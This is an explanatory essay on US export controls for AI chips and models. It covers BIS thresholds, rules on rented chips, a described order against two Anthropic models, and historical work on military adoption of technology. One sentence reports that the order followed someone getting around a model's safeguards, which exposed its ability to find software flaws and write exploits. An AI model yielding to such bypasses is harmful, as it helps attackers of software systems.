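# Should export controls on AI chips and models be guided by absorptive capacity or by frontier capability?

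## What is absorptive capacity, and why might it matter for export controls?

Export controls require firms to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, mainly to keep China from training and running the most capable AI systems. The policy rests on a belief that whoever has the best models, and the chips to run them, will have the stronger army and the richer economy. Critics think the gains depend more on skilled people, usable data and institutions that can change how they work, and that Washington should design its controls accordingly.

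Two states with the same AI model can benefit from it unequally. One army might keep its repair records in a single database, employ engineers who can connect the model to it, and let a motor pool change its inspection schedule when the software spots a part about to fail. Another might keep its records on paper and in a dozen incompatible systems, have no engineers to spare, and be bound by a regulation that fixes the schedule. The model would score the same on any test in both countries, but only the first army would have fewer broken trucks. States already share models. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security.

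### Where the idea comes from

The two armies differ in absorptive capacity, which is an actor's ability to take in technology made elsewhere and put it to use, through skills, data, infrastructure and organisation. The term comes from the study of firms. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and apply it commercially, and they argued that this depends largely on what the firm already knows. They drew partly on the psychology of learning, citing an experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who met LISP as their first language. Firms build such prior knowledge through their own research, through manufacturing, and by sending staff for technical training. In Cohen and Levinthal's model, research spending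 therefore both produces new knowledge and equips the firm to use what others discover.

A firm's absorptive capacity is more than the sum of what its employees know. A brilliant engineer may follow every outside development, but the firm gains little if nobody else understands what the engineer passes on. A firm also cannot simply buy the capacity by hiring or by acquiring another company, because much of the necessary knowledge is tacit and specific to the firm, such as who knows what, which routines matter, and where a new tool would fit. Absorptive capacity also accumulates, so a firm that has some can acquire more easily. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up, partly because it can no longer tell which developments are important. Cohen and Levinthal called this "lockout".

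Criscuolo and Narula (2008), in *A novel approach to national technological accumulation and absorptive capacity*, extended the idea from firms to countries. They proposed that a country far behind the technological frontier learns mostly through trade and foreign investment, while a country close to it faces more complex outside knowledge and has to create more of its own. Foster-McGregor and Mohnen (2023), in *The factors that shape a country's ability to benefit from international R&D*, reviewed the evidence and named education, domestic research and the removal of barriers to adoption as the main priorities. The idea fits countries less precisely than firms, though. A firm sees fairly soon whether new knowledge has helped it, whereas a state contains thousands of organisations that may differ enormously, and an army may learn only in a war whether its new software is useful.

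The Department of Defense has nonetheless adopted the term. Its directive on security cooperation, *DoDD 5132.03* (2016), requires planners to consider an allied or partner nation's absorptive capacity when they judge whether assistance can succeed. Export controls would instead apply the concept to rivals. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, draws on related ideas from two scholars of military power, Michael Horowitz, who ties the speed of adoption to money and organisational change, and Jeffrey Ding, who thinks states gain more from spreading a technology than from inventing it.

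For AI, absorptive capacity has roughly four parts:

- **Skilled labour** includes the engineers who adapt a model to a task and the ordinary users who know when to distrust it.
- **Data infrastructure** means records that a machine can read, and the networks and storage that hold them. Steckler quotes the manager of a US Army AI project who said in 2024 that the Army's data was scattered and unlabelled, so even a very rich military can be short of this.
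- **Integration** is the work of connecting a model to data, software, equipment and working procedures so that it does a job.
- **Organisation** covers budgets, rules, training and the willingness to change them. The US Army began developing a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on one in 2025, which gives Steckler his measure of how slowly a large force can move.

### From chip to fielded use

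Frontier capability means what the most capable AI models at a given time can do, and the ability to train such models. This standard rises as models improve. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no fixed threshold for size or computing power. Licensing officials need something they can measure, so in practice they control inputs and use numbers as stand-ins for capability.

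The chain behind a working AI application starts with chipmaking machines and the chips they produce. Chips supply compute, the computing power that developers use to build and run models. This stage has the most controls. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis from early 2025, describes American restrictions on chipmaking equipment, on the fast memory that AI chips need and on the chips themselves. It also describes a rule that made American toolmakers pull their service engineers out of China's advanced chip plants, which restricted know-how as much as hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces these rules, rates chips largely by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation.

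Developers train a model using chips and data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how they collect and clean data, spend weeks or months on "pre-training" with tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and then refine the result with further training that takes less compute but a lot of human labour. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting model is a set of numbers, called parameters or "weights". In January 2025 the US government extended export controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*), but the next administration dropped the rule before its main obligations took effect.

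Such a rule does little to restrict an open-weight model such as Qwen, whose developer publishes the weights so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Capability can also spread through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues note that this can work even when the teacher's weights are secret.

Running a finished model for users, called inference, also requires chips, so chip controls can limit both who trains models and how much anyone can run them. A government can also cut off access to a model that someone else is running. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the first case, in June 2026, when the Commerce Department told the American developer Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans,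 so it switched the models off for everyone.

A model that answers questions still has to be integrated into a system before it can do a job. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access, filters and links to other applications. An army has to go further and connect the model to maps, sensors, secure networks and a chain of command. Fielding follows integration and means putting a system into regular use by its intended users, rather than testing or buying it. Diffusion is the spread of the technology across the firms, agencies and military units that could use it.

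Few export controls apply at this end of the chain. End-use and end-user controls come closest, because they require a licence based on what an item is for or who will use it, whatever its technical performance. But even these apply only to something a seller ships or a service a provider runs. A ministry doesn't need a foreign licence to clean up its own records, nor does a regiment need one to rewrite its own manual.

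### The argument against chip-centred controls

The case for absorptive capacity as a guide to policy runs in three steps:

1. Differences in the AI that armies and economies have fielded come mostly from differences in absorptive capacity.
2. Denying a rival chips or frontier models therefore changes its fielded AI little.
3. Governments should therefore redesign their controls around absorptive capacity.

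A 2026 opinion piece in The Washington Times separates training from deployment and argues that deployment depends less on the best processor than on scale, reliability and integration, since a trained model can run on older hardware. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, takes nearly the opposite view. He expects compute to be decisive, though he grants that talent, data and energy also matter.

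The claim about what explains fielded AI could turn out false if AI becomes easier to absorb. Cohen and Levinthal allowed for this, arguing that a firm's own prior research adds nothing to its absorptive capacity when outside knowledge takes no special expertise to use. A chatbot that understands plain language may be close to that case. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal platform for generative AI, reached 1.7 million active users in roughly six months, according to *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Those users built 100,000 AI agents with tools that require little or no programming. If better models do some of the engineers' work, frontier capability partly substitutes for absorptive capacity, and it becomes harder to compare the two as rival explanations. But the number of users does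 not show whether any unit fights, repairs or supplies differently.

Steckler relays an official's account that computer vision raised the pace of Maven, the US military's targeting system, from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that the pace rose to 5,000 after Anthropic's model Claude was added. This fivefold gain within one organisation is ambiguous evidence that the model mattered more than the institution, because the same change also streamlined the operators' workflow, and the Pentagon had been developing Maven since 2017. A force without those years of work might have had no system to add Claude to.

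Even if absorptive capacity explains most of the present differences between users, taking chips away could still have a large effect, because comparing users who all have chips may not show what happens when one loses them. For example, a ministry might have enough engineers to keep a model working in 20 offices and enough chips to serve 100. Its engineers are the binding constraint, meaning that their shortage limits output now and more chips would not help. If the ministry lost half its chips, it would still serve 20 offices, and if it lost nine-tenths, it would serve 10. But if it had first trained enough engineers for 80 offices, losing half its chips would reduce the number it serves from 80 to 50. On these made-up figures, chip denial hurts a rival more as the rival gets better at absorbing AI.

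It is unclear how close real economies are to that point, and a shortage of compute for inference could still limit how much AI they can use. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary, puts US compute at about ten times China's and argues that the number of AI "employees" an economy can deploy depends directly on its chips. Ding, whose work underpins much of the case for diffusion, said in an interview with Wang (2025), *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that many Chinese companies would still prefer Nvidia's chips for running models as well as for training them. Even the Washington Times piece says older hardware will do on the condition that it is available in large quantities. If organisations learn to use AI by using it, as Cohen and Levinthal's account would suggest, a shortage of chips today could also leave them with less absorptive capacity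 later.

The call for redesign can fail even if the steps before it are right, because a government can't necessarily withhold the input that matters most. *Beyond Chips*, from the American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, lists data, manufacturing capacity and human capital among China's strengths and describes compute as one of the few AI inputs that is both scarce and open to supply-chain controls. A chip has a maker, a serial number and a customs form, whereas absorptive capacity lies in habits and working relationships inside another country. Someone who accepts the first two steps might therefore conclude that export controls are the wrong instrument altogether and that the money should go to adoption at home. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, made an argument of that kind, calling for building the Pentagon's own policy, workforce and infrastructure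 capacity.

Redesigning the controls also assumes that they are meant to limit how much AI a rival deploys, but officials may have a narrower aim. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that the June 2026 order came after someone found a way around a model's safeguards, which exposed its ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. A single competent team with access to the model might be enough to pose that danger, even if the rest of its country's ministries were slow to adopt AI.

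## What do current US controls restrict?

The first US restrictions on AI chip exports, in 2022, depended mainly on a chip's performance. Newer rules also depend on who owns the buyer, who rents computing time in the data centre where the chips are installed, and what that customer runs there.

### Chips above a threshold

The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security released on 7 October 2022 covered advanced computing chips, the computers that contain them and chipmaking equipment (*Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). A chip needed a licence for China if it both scored at least 4,800 on the measure now called total processing performance (TPP) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The data-exchange condition targeted training, because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to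 one another. Nvidia's A100, then the standard training chip, met both conditions. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, so Nvidia could legally sell it to China.

BIS closed this route in October 2023 by dropping the data-exchange condition. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 then needed a licence. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also needed one if its performance per square millimetre of silicon was high enough, since a buyer could otherwise have assembled the same computing power from many small chips. Nvidia next designed the H20, which fell outside these rules. It had a TPP of about 2,400 but very fast memory, which matters a great deal when a model is answering users, so it was weak for training but rather good for inference. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia by letter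 that the H20 needed a licence too, and by August it had begun to grant such licences.

The 2023 rules also applied the licence requirement to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it wanted the chips. A Chinese cloud firm therefore could not avoid the requirement by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore.

Later rules extended the controls further up the supply chain. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*, a law firm's summary, it also added eight "red flags", warning signs that sellers must look out for. The next month, the Bureau of Industry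 and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added requirements for foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. When a designer that the bureau has not approved orders an advanced logic chip, the foundry must presume that the chip is a restricted AI chip unless the foundry can show otherwise.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

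In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published a rule that would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. It sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could have bought chips with few limits. Most other countries, including India, Brazil and Singapore, would have had national allowances, generally 790 million TPP in total through 2027, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. China, Russia and the other states under a US arms embargo would have remained barred from buying them.

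The rule controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that only the largest training runs had approached at the time.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally rescind most of it until November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that BIS kept an exception for companies that need the chips for manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the provision that puts foreign-made chips under US control when they depend on American technology.

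### Chips that China may buy

Until January 2026, an American company that applied to sell an advanced AI chip to China faced a presumption of denial, meaning officials would refuse unless they found a strong reason to approve the sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the licence requirement but introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify for this review, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are too powerful. The H200 has more than three times the TPP that triggered a licence requirement in 2023.

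The seller must show that the sale will not make American customers wait longer for their own chips or lead foundries to divert capacity from those customers. A US-based laboratory with no stake in the deal must test samples from every shipment before it leaves the country.

BIS also caps volume. The introduction to the rule limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50% of the units shipped to US customers, while the legal text applies the 50% to aggregate TPP. Both versions compare sales of the same chip, so they should usually give the same result. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s to US customers by the date of its application, it could send up to 500,000 to China. The cap therefore rises with US demand and does not depend on how much compute a Chinese laboratory or army could use. BIS said it wanted to keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding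 those of the United States, a goal that concerns the total stock of compute.

Most of the remaining conditions concern the customer. The seller must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence users or uses, and that no such user will get remote access to them. If the buyer rents out computing power, the seller must give BIS a list of the intended remote customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The buyer needs BIS's agreement to share model weights trained on the chips with anyone not named in the application. It also may not give barred military users access, even remotely, to algorithms trained on the chips.

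The relaxation covers only direct exports from the United States to users inside China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial, although it might get a licence for the same chips in Shanghai. Before November 2026, it had the easier option of renting H200s in Malaysia from another company.

### Rented chips

Renting was legal because BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that a company supplying computing power over a network was not exporting anything, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chips stayed where they were and only the results crossed the border. This advice predated modern AI, and by the 2020s it allowed a Chinese developer to train a model on chips that it could not lawfully have bought.

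The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, closes most of this gap. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that it knows will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. A foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese. Officials review these applications case by case.

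The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP equals about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, or 95 servers of the common eight-chip type. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second for ordinary calculations, and multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800 per chip. The score is the same with 8-bit numbers, because the chip works twice as fast on numbers half as long.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 | Review of a direct sale to China |
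|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 5,000 | 2,400 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 570 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 330 | Presumption of denial |

This is tiny compared with the clusters that developers use to train leading models. A data centre at the threshold can perform at most 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If it sustained 40% of that rate, which is realistic for training, it would need more than ten years to reach the 10^26 operations at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have begun to control a model. But it could adapt an existing open-weight model or run one for many users. In practice, the threshold restricts large-scale inference, but that alone doesn't prove that officials meant it to, because BIS may have chosen a low number to stop developers from combining small rentals into a large cluster.

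Several provisions make the rule hard to avoid. Morrison Foerster explain that the threshold applies across "linked data centres", meaning sites that share work and data as a single system, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a customer's chips between two connected buildings. The rule also continues to apply after the chips are sold. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later signs a Chinese customer above the threshold, it needs a licence at that point, even if it bought the chips second-hand. Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. BIS also made assertions about whether some earlier rentals had been lawful, and Morrison Foerster call those assertions contestable.

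BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems" because they "do not pose the same national security threat". These systems choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social media app plays next, and they are among the most profitable uses of AI. A Chinese retailer can therefore rent thousands of restricted chips in Malaysia to recommend products, while a Chinese chatbot company needs a licence for the same chips. This distinction may be hard to enforce, because chips that run recommender systems can also train language models, and the data centre's owner may see only that the chips are in use.

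The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers chips unusually likely to be diverted to forbidden buyers. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The licence requirement targets geography more than ability. Singapore, for example, is listed because chips might pass through it. A further provision tightens the January 2025 foundry rule, giving chip designers in countries that need a licence fewer ways to show that their product is not a restricted AI chip.

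*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Chinese companies may still build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad. The rule covers shipments and transfers abroad, so it does not apply when a chip is sold from one American address to another.

### Models

Formally rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule removed the legal category that BIS had created for model weights. The published rules therefore control the chips used to train a model far more tightly than the model itself. The order that made Anthropic withdraw its two best models in June 2026 had a different legal basis.

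That order took the form of an "is informed" letter, according to TIMEWELL, a Japanese company that writes about export controls. BIS uses these letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence for something the general rules allow without one. The agency had already sent them to Nvidia, over the A100 in August 2022 and the H20 in 2025. A letter needs no public notice and can take effect the day it arrives.

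The letter to Anthropic covered access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to the company statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that this included Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The order would have shut out a British engineer working in San Francisco but not an American in Beijing. Most export rules depend on where an item goes or where a company is based, but this one applied to citizens of every foreign state, including the closest US allies.

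As part of its shutdown, Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud service to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Anthropic called the gap in Fable 5's safeguards narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The company also argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt the release of new frontier models.

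The Commerce Department terminated the directive on 30 June, eighteen days after issuing it, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of government measures.

The legal basis is hard to assess because the government did not publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted within days. The letter is also hard to reconcile with what BIS had told companies for years. According to Wiley, the agency had held that an American firm exports nothing when foreigners use software on its servers, provided that they cannot download the program and receive no code or controlled technology. That seems to cover someone in Paris who types a question to Claude.

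The episode is the clearest case of a control aimed at frontier capability. The order singled out two models because of what they could do, and the number of chips used to build or run them played no visible part. The order was also very blunt, since every customer lost access because of a worry about one kind of misuse.

The November rule was the latest published change to the chip controls at the start of December 2026. Gonzalez (2026) explained it to compliance officers on 3 December in *New BIS rule targets AI chips flowing to China through third countries*. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, so details may change. The House of Representatives has passed a bill on remote access, and senators have proposed others that would have the Commerce Department track chips or let Congress review licences, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect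 access* (2026). The government does not normally publish "is informed" letters, so another covering models could be in force without outsiders knowing.

### Training, running and the official reasons

In a later press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described its 2022 and 2023 rules as limiting China's access to advanced chips that are "critical for military advantage". That phrase could support a focus on either frontier capability or absorptive capacity, because an army could gain its advantage from a single exceptional model or from running ordinary models in thousands of units.

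The November 2026 rule is more specific, though BIS described its aim in two ways. In the summary, officials wrote that the restrictions would make it harder for companies from the embargoed countries to use American chips "to train" advanced models, which suggests that the policy is about who can build the next leading model. In the background section, they wrote of computing power "that can be used for training or running" such models. (The text uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", because an executive order substituted that term for "AI" in government documents. It does not refer only to machines that surpass humans.) The operative provisions support the wider reading, because they count the computing power a customer receives whether the customer uses it to train models or to run them.

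The dangers that BIS lists also involve both frontier capability and absorptive capacity. A few specialists with an exceptional model might be enough to develop weapons of mass destruction or advanced conventional weapons. For coordinated cyber-espionage and disinformation, an attacker may want to run a merely good model around the clock against thousands of targets. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives a more modest aim, that renting should not undo the existing limits on shipping. It also states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which may help explain why the rule's aims are not entirely uniform.

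These official reasons do not include slowing the general spread of AI through China's economy. The exemption for recommender systems suggests that officials were willing to allow some of that spread, at least where they saw little military value. Morrison Foerster read the policy since 2022 more broadly, as an effort to limit the compute Chinese companies can use to develop and deploy frontier models for both military and civilian purposes. Whatever officials intended, the rules do limit the compute available to a Chinese firm that wants to rent 1,000 H100s abroad to run customer service.

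US controls already restrict both chips and users, so the choice between the two approaches is partly out of date. Since 2023 the rules have considered a company's ownership as well as its location. The licence for an H200 depends on whether a military user will have access to the chip, even remotely. The licence for a data centre in Johor depends on who its tenants are and whether they will use the chips to recommend videos or train chatbots. These provisions are based on the user's identity and purpose. A seller must exclude any military user, whether it would leave the chips idle or put them to work within a month. For civilian buyers in China, case-by-case review leaves officials free to consider how much a particular customer could do with the chips, but BIS does not require the seller to certify anything about the customer's engineers, data or record of using AI.

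## Why might the ability to use AI matter more than having the best model?

Officials who license AI chips do not ask how well a buyer could use them. Some political scientists who study technology and the balance of power argue that skill in using a technology has often mattered more than having it first. But nearly all of their evidence predates AI, so how well the argument applies to AI depends largely on how closely AI resembles the ships, dynamos and radios in their cases.

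### What a military has to change

The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 and at first valued it mainly as a base for planes that spotted targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, realised that a carrier could serve as a mobile airfield and attack on its own. Similarly, in the mid-nineteenth century, every country in Europe could get railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but Prussia was the first to work out how to combine them and move its forces quickly.

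Both cases appear in Horowitz (2018), *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, which applies his older "adoption-capacity theory" to AI. On this theory, which militaries adopt an innovation and how fast it spreads depend on its financial cost and on how hard it is for a military to reorganise around it. The financial cost depends on the unit price and on whether the equipment also has civilian buyers, since commercial products tend to spread faster. The difficulty of reorganising depends on how far a force must change its idea of its main task, and on whether the change threatens its most prestigious people, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

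Rich states adopt a military innovation first when the main obstacle is money, and the balance of power may hardly change. If the main obstacle is reorganisation, the leading military may fail to adopt the innovation because it sees little reason to change. Some innovations, such as carrier warfare, are both expensive and hard to organise. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and never did, because it is so difficult to launch and recover aircraft at sea and coordinate them with a fleet.

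The organisational half of the theory is hard to test. According to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* of Horowitz's 2010 book, he used internal documents to judge how broadly a military defined its task, budgets to judge how much it experimented, and the time since a regime change or a lost war to judge how rigid it had become. But he measured the organisational capital an innovation demands by what its first adopter had, so the first adopter has enough by definition.

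Capacity may also matter less when the motive is strong. In *The spread of military innovations*, Gilli and Gilli reworked one of Horowitz's cases, the spread of suicide terrorism, and found that it did not support his theory once they had dealt with problems in his research design. They think one also has to consider the tactical incentive to overcome a technologically superior enemy. A rival that looks too rigid to adopt AI might therefore adopt it anyway if it expects to lose a war without it.

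Horowitz compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which armies put into many different things, so the organisational difficulty of adopting it varies with the use. The Pentagon's Project Maven was fairly easy to accept when it began, because software that sorted drone footage threatened nobody's status. The Navy was less welcoming to the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier without a pilot. The Navy declined to develop an armed drone from that design and bought a refuelling drone to support its piloted jets.

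He was unsure how fast military AI would spread and described two possibilities. If armies can use much the same algorithms as shops and banks, companies around the world will copy one another and no country will keep a lead for long. But if the most valuable uses are purely military, such as software that coordinates a whole battle, the first country to develop them could stay ahead for some time.

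How widely AI spreads could depend on computing power. A finished algorithm is software that is easy to copy, but training one takes expensive hardware. If companies in most countries could not obtain that hardware, Horowitz expected AI to spread only through trade, agreements between governments, or theft. Export controls are meant to create similar limits. He also assumed that an algorithm needs far less computing power to run than to train, which described the image classifiers of 2018 better than it describes a large language model with millions of users.

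### Engineers and inventors

Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies. He focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. These keep improving, have uses in many sectors, and bring large gains only when the things around them change too. When factory owners first bought electric power, they replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine, and they gained very little. The large gains came later, when they gave every machine its own motor and rearranged the factory.

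Ding writes in his book that "it is ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter most". In an interview with Garcia (2024), *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*, he disputes the common view that a country becomes the leading power by dominating invention in the newest industry. France produced many of the major breakthroughs of the First Industrial Revolution, but Britain had more people who understood applied mechanics. Between 1870 and 1913 the United States sent its best chemistry students to Germany for their doctorates, yet it pulled ahead because it trained more mechanical engineers.

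Engineers matter in this account because they turn a craft into a routine by writing down standard methods that people with less talent or training can follow. Inventors can't do all of this themselves. Ding (2022), in *Techno-industrial Policy for New Infrastructure*, points out that a company with a good general algorithm still lacks the data to adapt it to each industry.

Ding uses Japan as an example of a country that led in the wrong things. Its productivity rose from about 30% of the American level to within 5%, its consumer electronics dominated world markets, and many people expected it to become the leading economy. But Japan was slower than the United States to adopt computers in its other industries, especially services. Ding blames this partly on a shortage of software engineers, which restrictive immigration rules and a centrally planned curriculum made worse. The Soviet Union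 is a starker case. By 1970 it spent a larger share of its national product on research than any other country, but still could not get the results into ordinary use.

These are a few large cases, and in each the winner had other advantages. Ding's argument also has some statistical support. *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023), his testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee, cites research in which measures of how widely information about new technology was circulating tracked later productivity better than research and development spending or patenting rates did. It also cites an estimate that 93% of productivity growth in rich countries came from knowledge that originated abroad.

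The 93% figure is hard to use against export controls because it describes mostly friendly countries that trade freely with one another. Ding lists openness to trade among the things that help a country adopt technology, and controls are meant to reduce that openness. He also told the senators that invention and adoption often go together, because the country that develops a method has a head start in spreading it and newcomers have trouble absorbing a technology without the unwritten know-how of the people who made it.

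Ding advises the United States to "run faster" at adopting AI, and he criticises "Fortress America", the attempt to stop American inventions from leaking out. He argues that China is better at inventing than at spreading its inventions, so the United States is likely to win a long contest anyway. He also told Garcia that if Washington closed every loophole in the controls, it might hold back China's whole economy, and that a rising power whose growth has stalled may become more aggressive. That worry makes sense only if Chinese companies need the restricted technology to spread AI, which would give chips a larger role than the rest of his argument suggests.

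AI may not be a general-purpose technology like electricity, though Ding's 2022 paper cites some early evidence that it is. Petralia ranked patent classes from 2005 to 2010 by general-purpose potential and placed image analysis sixth. Goldfarb and colleagues studied job advertisements and found that machine learning looked more general than blockchain, nanotechnology or 3D printing. Ding still advises some humility, since twenty years ago many people expected nanotechnology to transform everything.

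### Electricity goes to war

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) is the most direct attempt to apply this reasoning to armed forces. Ding and Dafoe call the effect of a general-purpose technology on armed forces a "general-purpose military transformation." They expect it to be broad, to work partly through industrial productivity, and to arrive late, and they look for all three features in the history of electricity.

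Electricity had many military uses. French troops used searchlights to watch the Prussian army during the siege of Paris, and within a few decades navies were using electricity to signal, to move and fire guns, and to calculate ranges. The dreadnought battleship depended on electrical instruments that let one director control all its big guns. In the First World War, the British jammed German radio signals, read German codes and tracked submarines by their transmissions.

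People mostly failed to predict how electricity would change warfare. Popular writers expected electric death rays, and the inventor of the Gatling gun imagined a machine that could kill entire armies at the flip of a switch. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who held more than 130 patents and inventions and did much to electrify the fleet, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Ding and Dafoe infer that AI forecasts focused on autonomous weapons are probably missing the uses that will matter most, perhaps in logistics, intelligence or communications.

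Electricity may have strengthened armies as much through industry as through its use on the battlefield. In the United States, electric motors supplied under 5% of the horsepower installed in manufacturing in 1899 and 55% by 1919. Electrified factories could mass-produce standard goods, including weapons. Britain began the First World War with 154 aeroplanes and ended it with factories that could make 30,000 a year. An army could therefore benefit greatly from electricity without owning any new electrical weapons. If AI makes factories more productive, it could strengthen an army in the same way, and export controls that exempted ordinary commercial uses would not prevent this.

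New technologies can also take decades to deliver their full benefits. Industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but American manufacturing did not see the full gain in productivity until the 1920s. Armed forces were about as slow. The Royal Navy first fitted electric firing to guns in the early 1870s, but by 1914 only about half of its battle fleet had guns under a central director. Aircraft carried radios by the end of the First World War, with poor results, and Germany did not finish equipping its whole air force with them until 1938.

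Ding and Dafoe apply the same timetable to AI. If AI's gestation period began with the deep-learning advances of the early 2010s, it could last until around the 2050s. They caution that some evidence suggests each new general-purpose technology has taken less time than the last to raise productivity.

### Russian radios and Russian submarines

Ding and Dafoe also argue that the armies that gain most from a general-purpose technology are those that can draw on a strong civilian industry in it. They call this the "industrial dependency hypothesis". Civilians have many more uses for electricity than soldiers do, so most of the investment and experts end up outside the army. Fiske complained that sailors who became good with electricity left for colleges and companies. A technology used in every unit needs trained people in every unit, whereas a single weapon may need only a small group of specialists.

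To test this, they compared Britain and Russia before and during the First World War. Britain had a strong electrical industry, and its army and navy were among the best in the world at communicating by wire and radio. Russia had no leading electrical companies of its own, and it took until 1930 to generate as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910.

The Russian military paid for electrical research and foreign travel, trained scientists, tested new equipment and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country. Its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent officers to study them in 1877, and in 1904 the Russian military became the first to jam enemy radio in combat. But these successes were confined to small parts of the military. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones and a few Morse machines. The Russians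 lacked both the equipment and the knowledge to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans could read their marching orders. Germany won the battle and took 100,000 prisoners.

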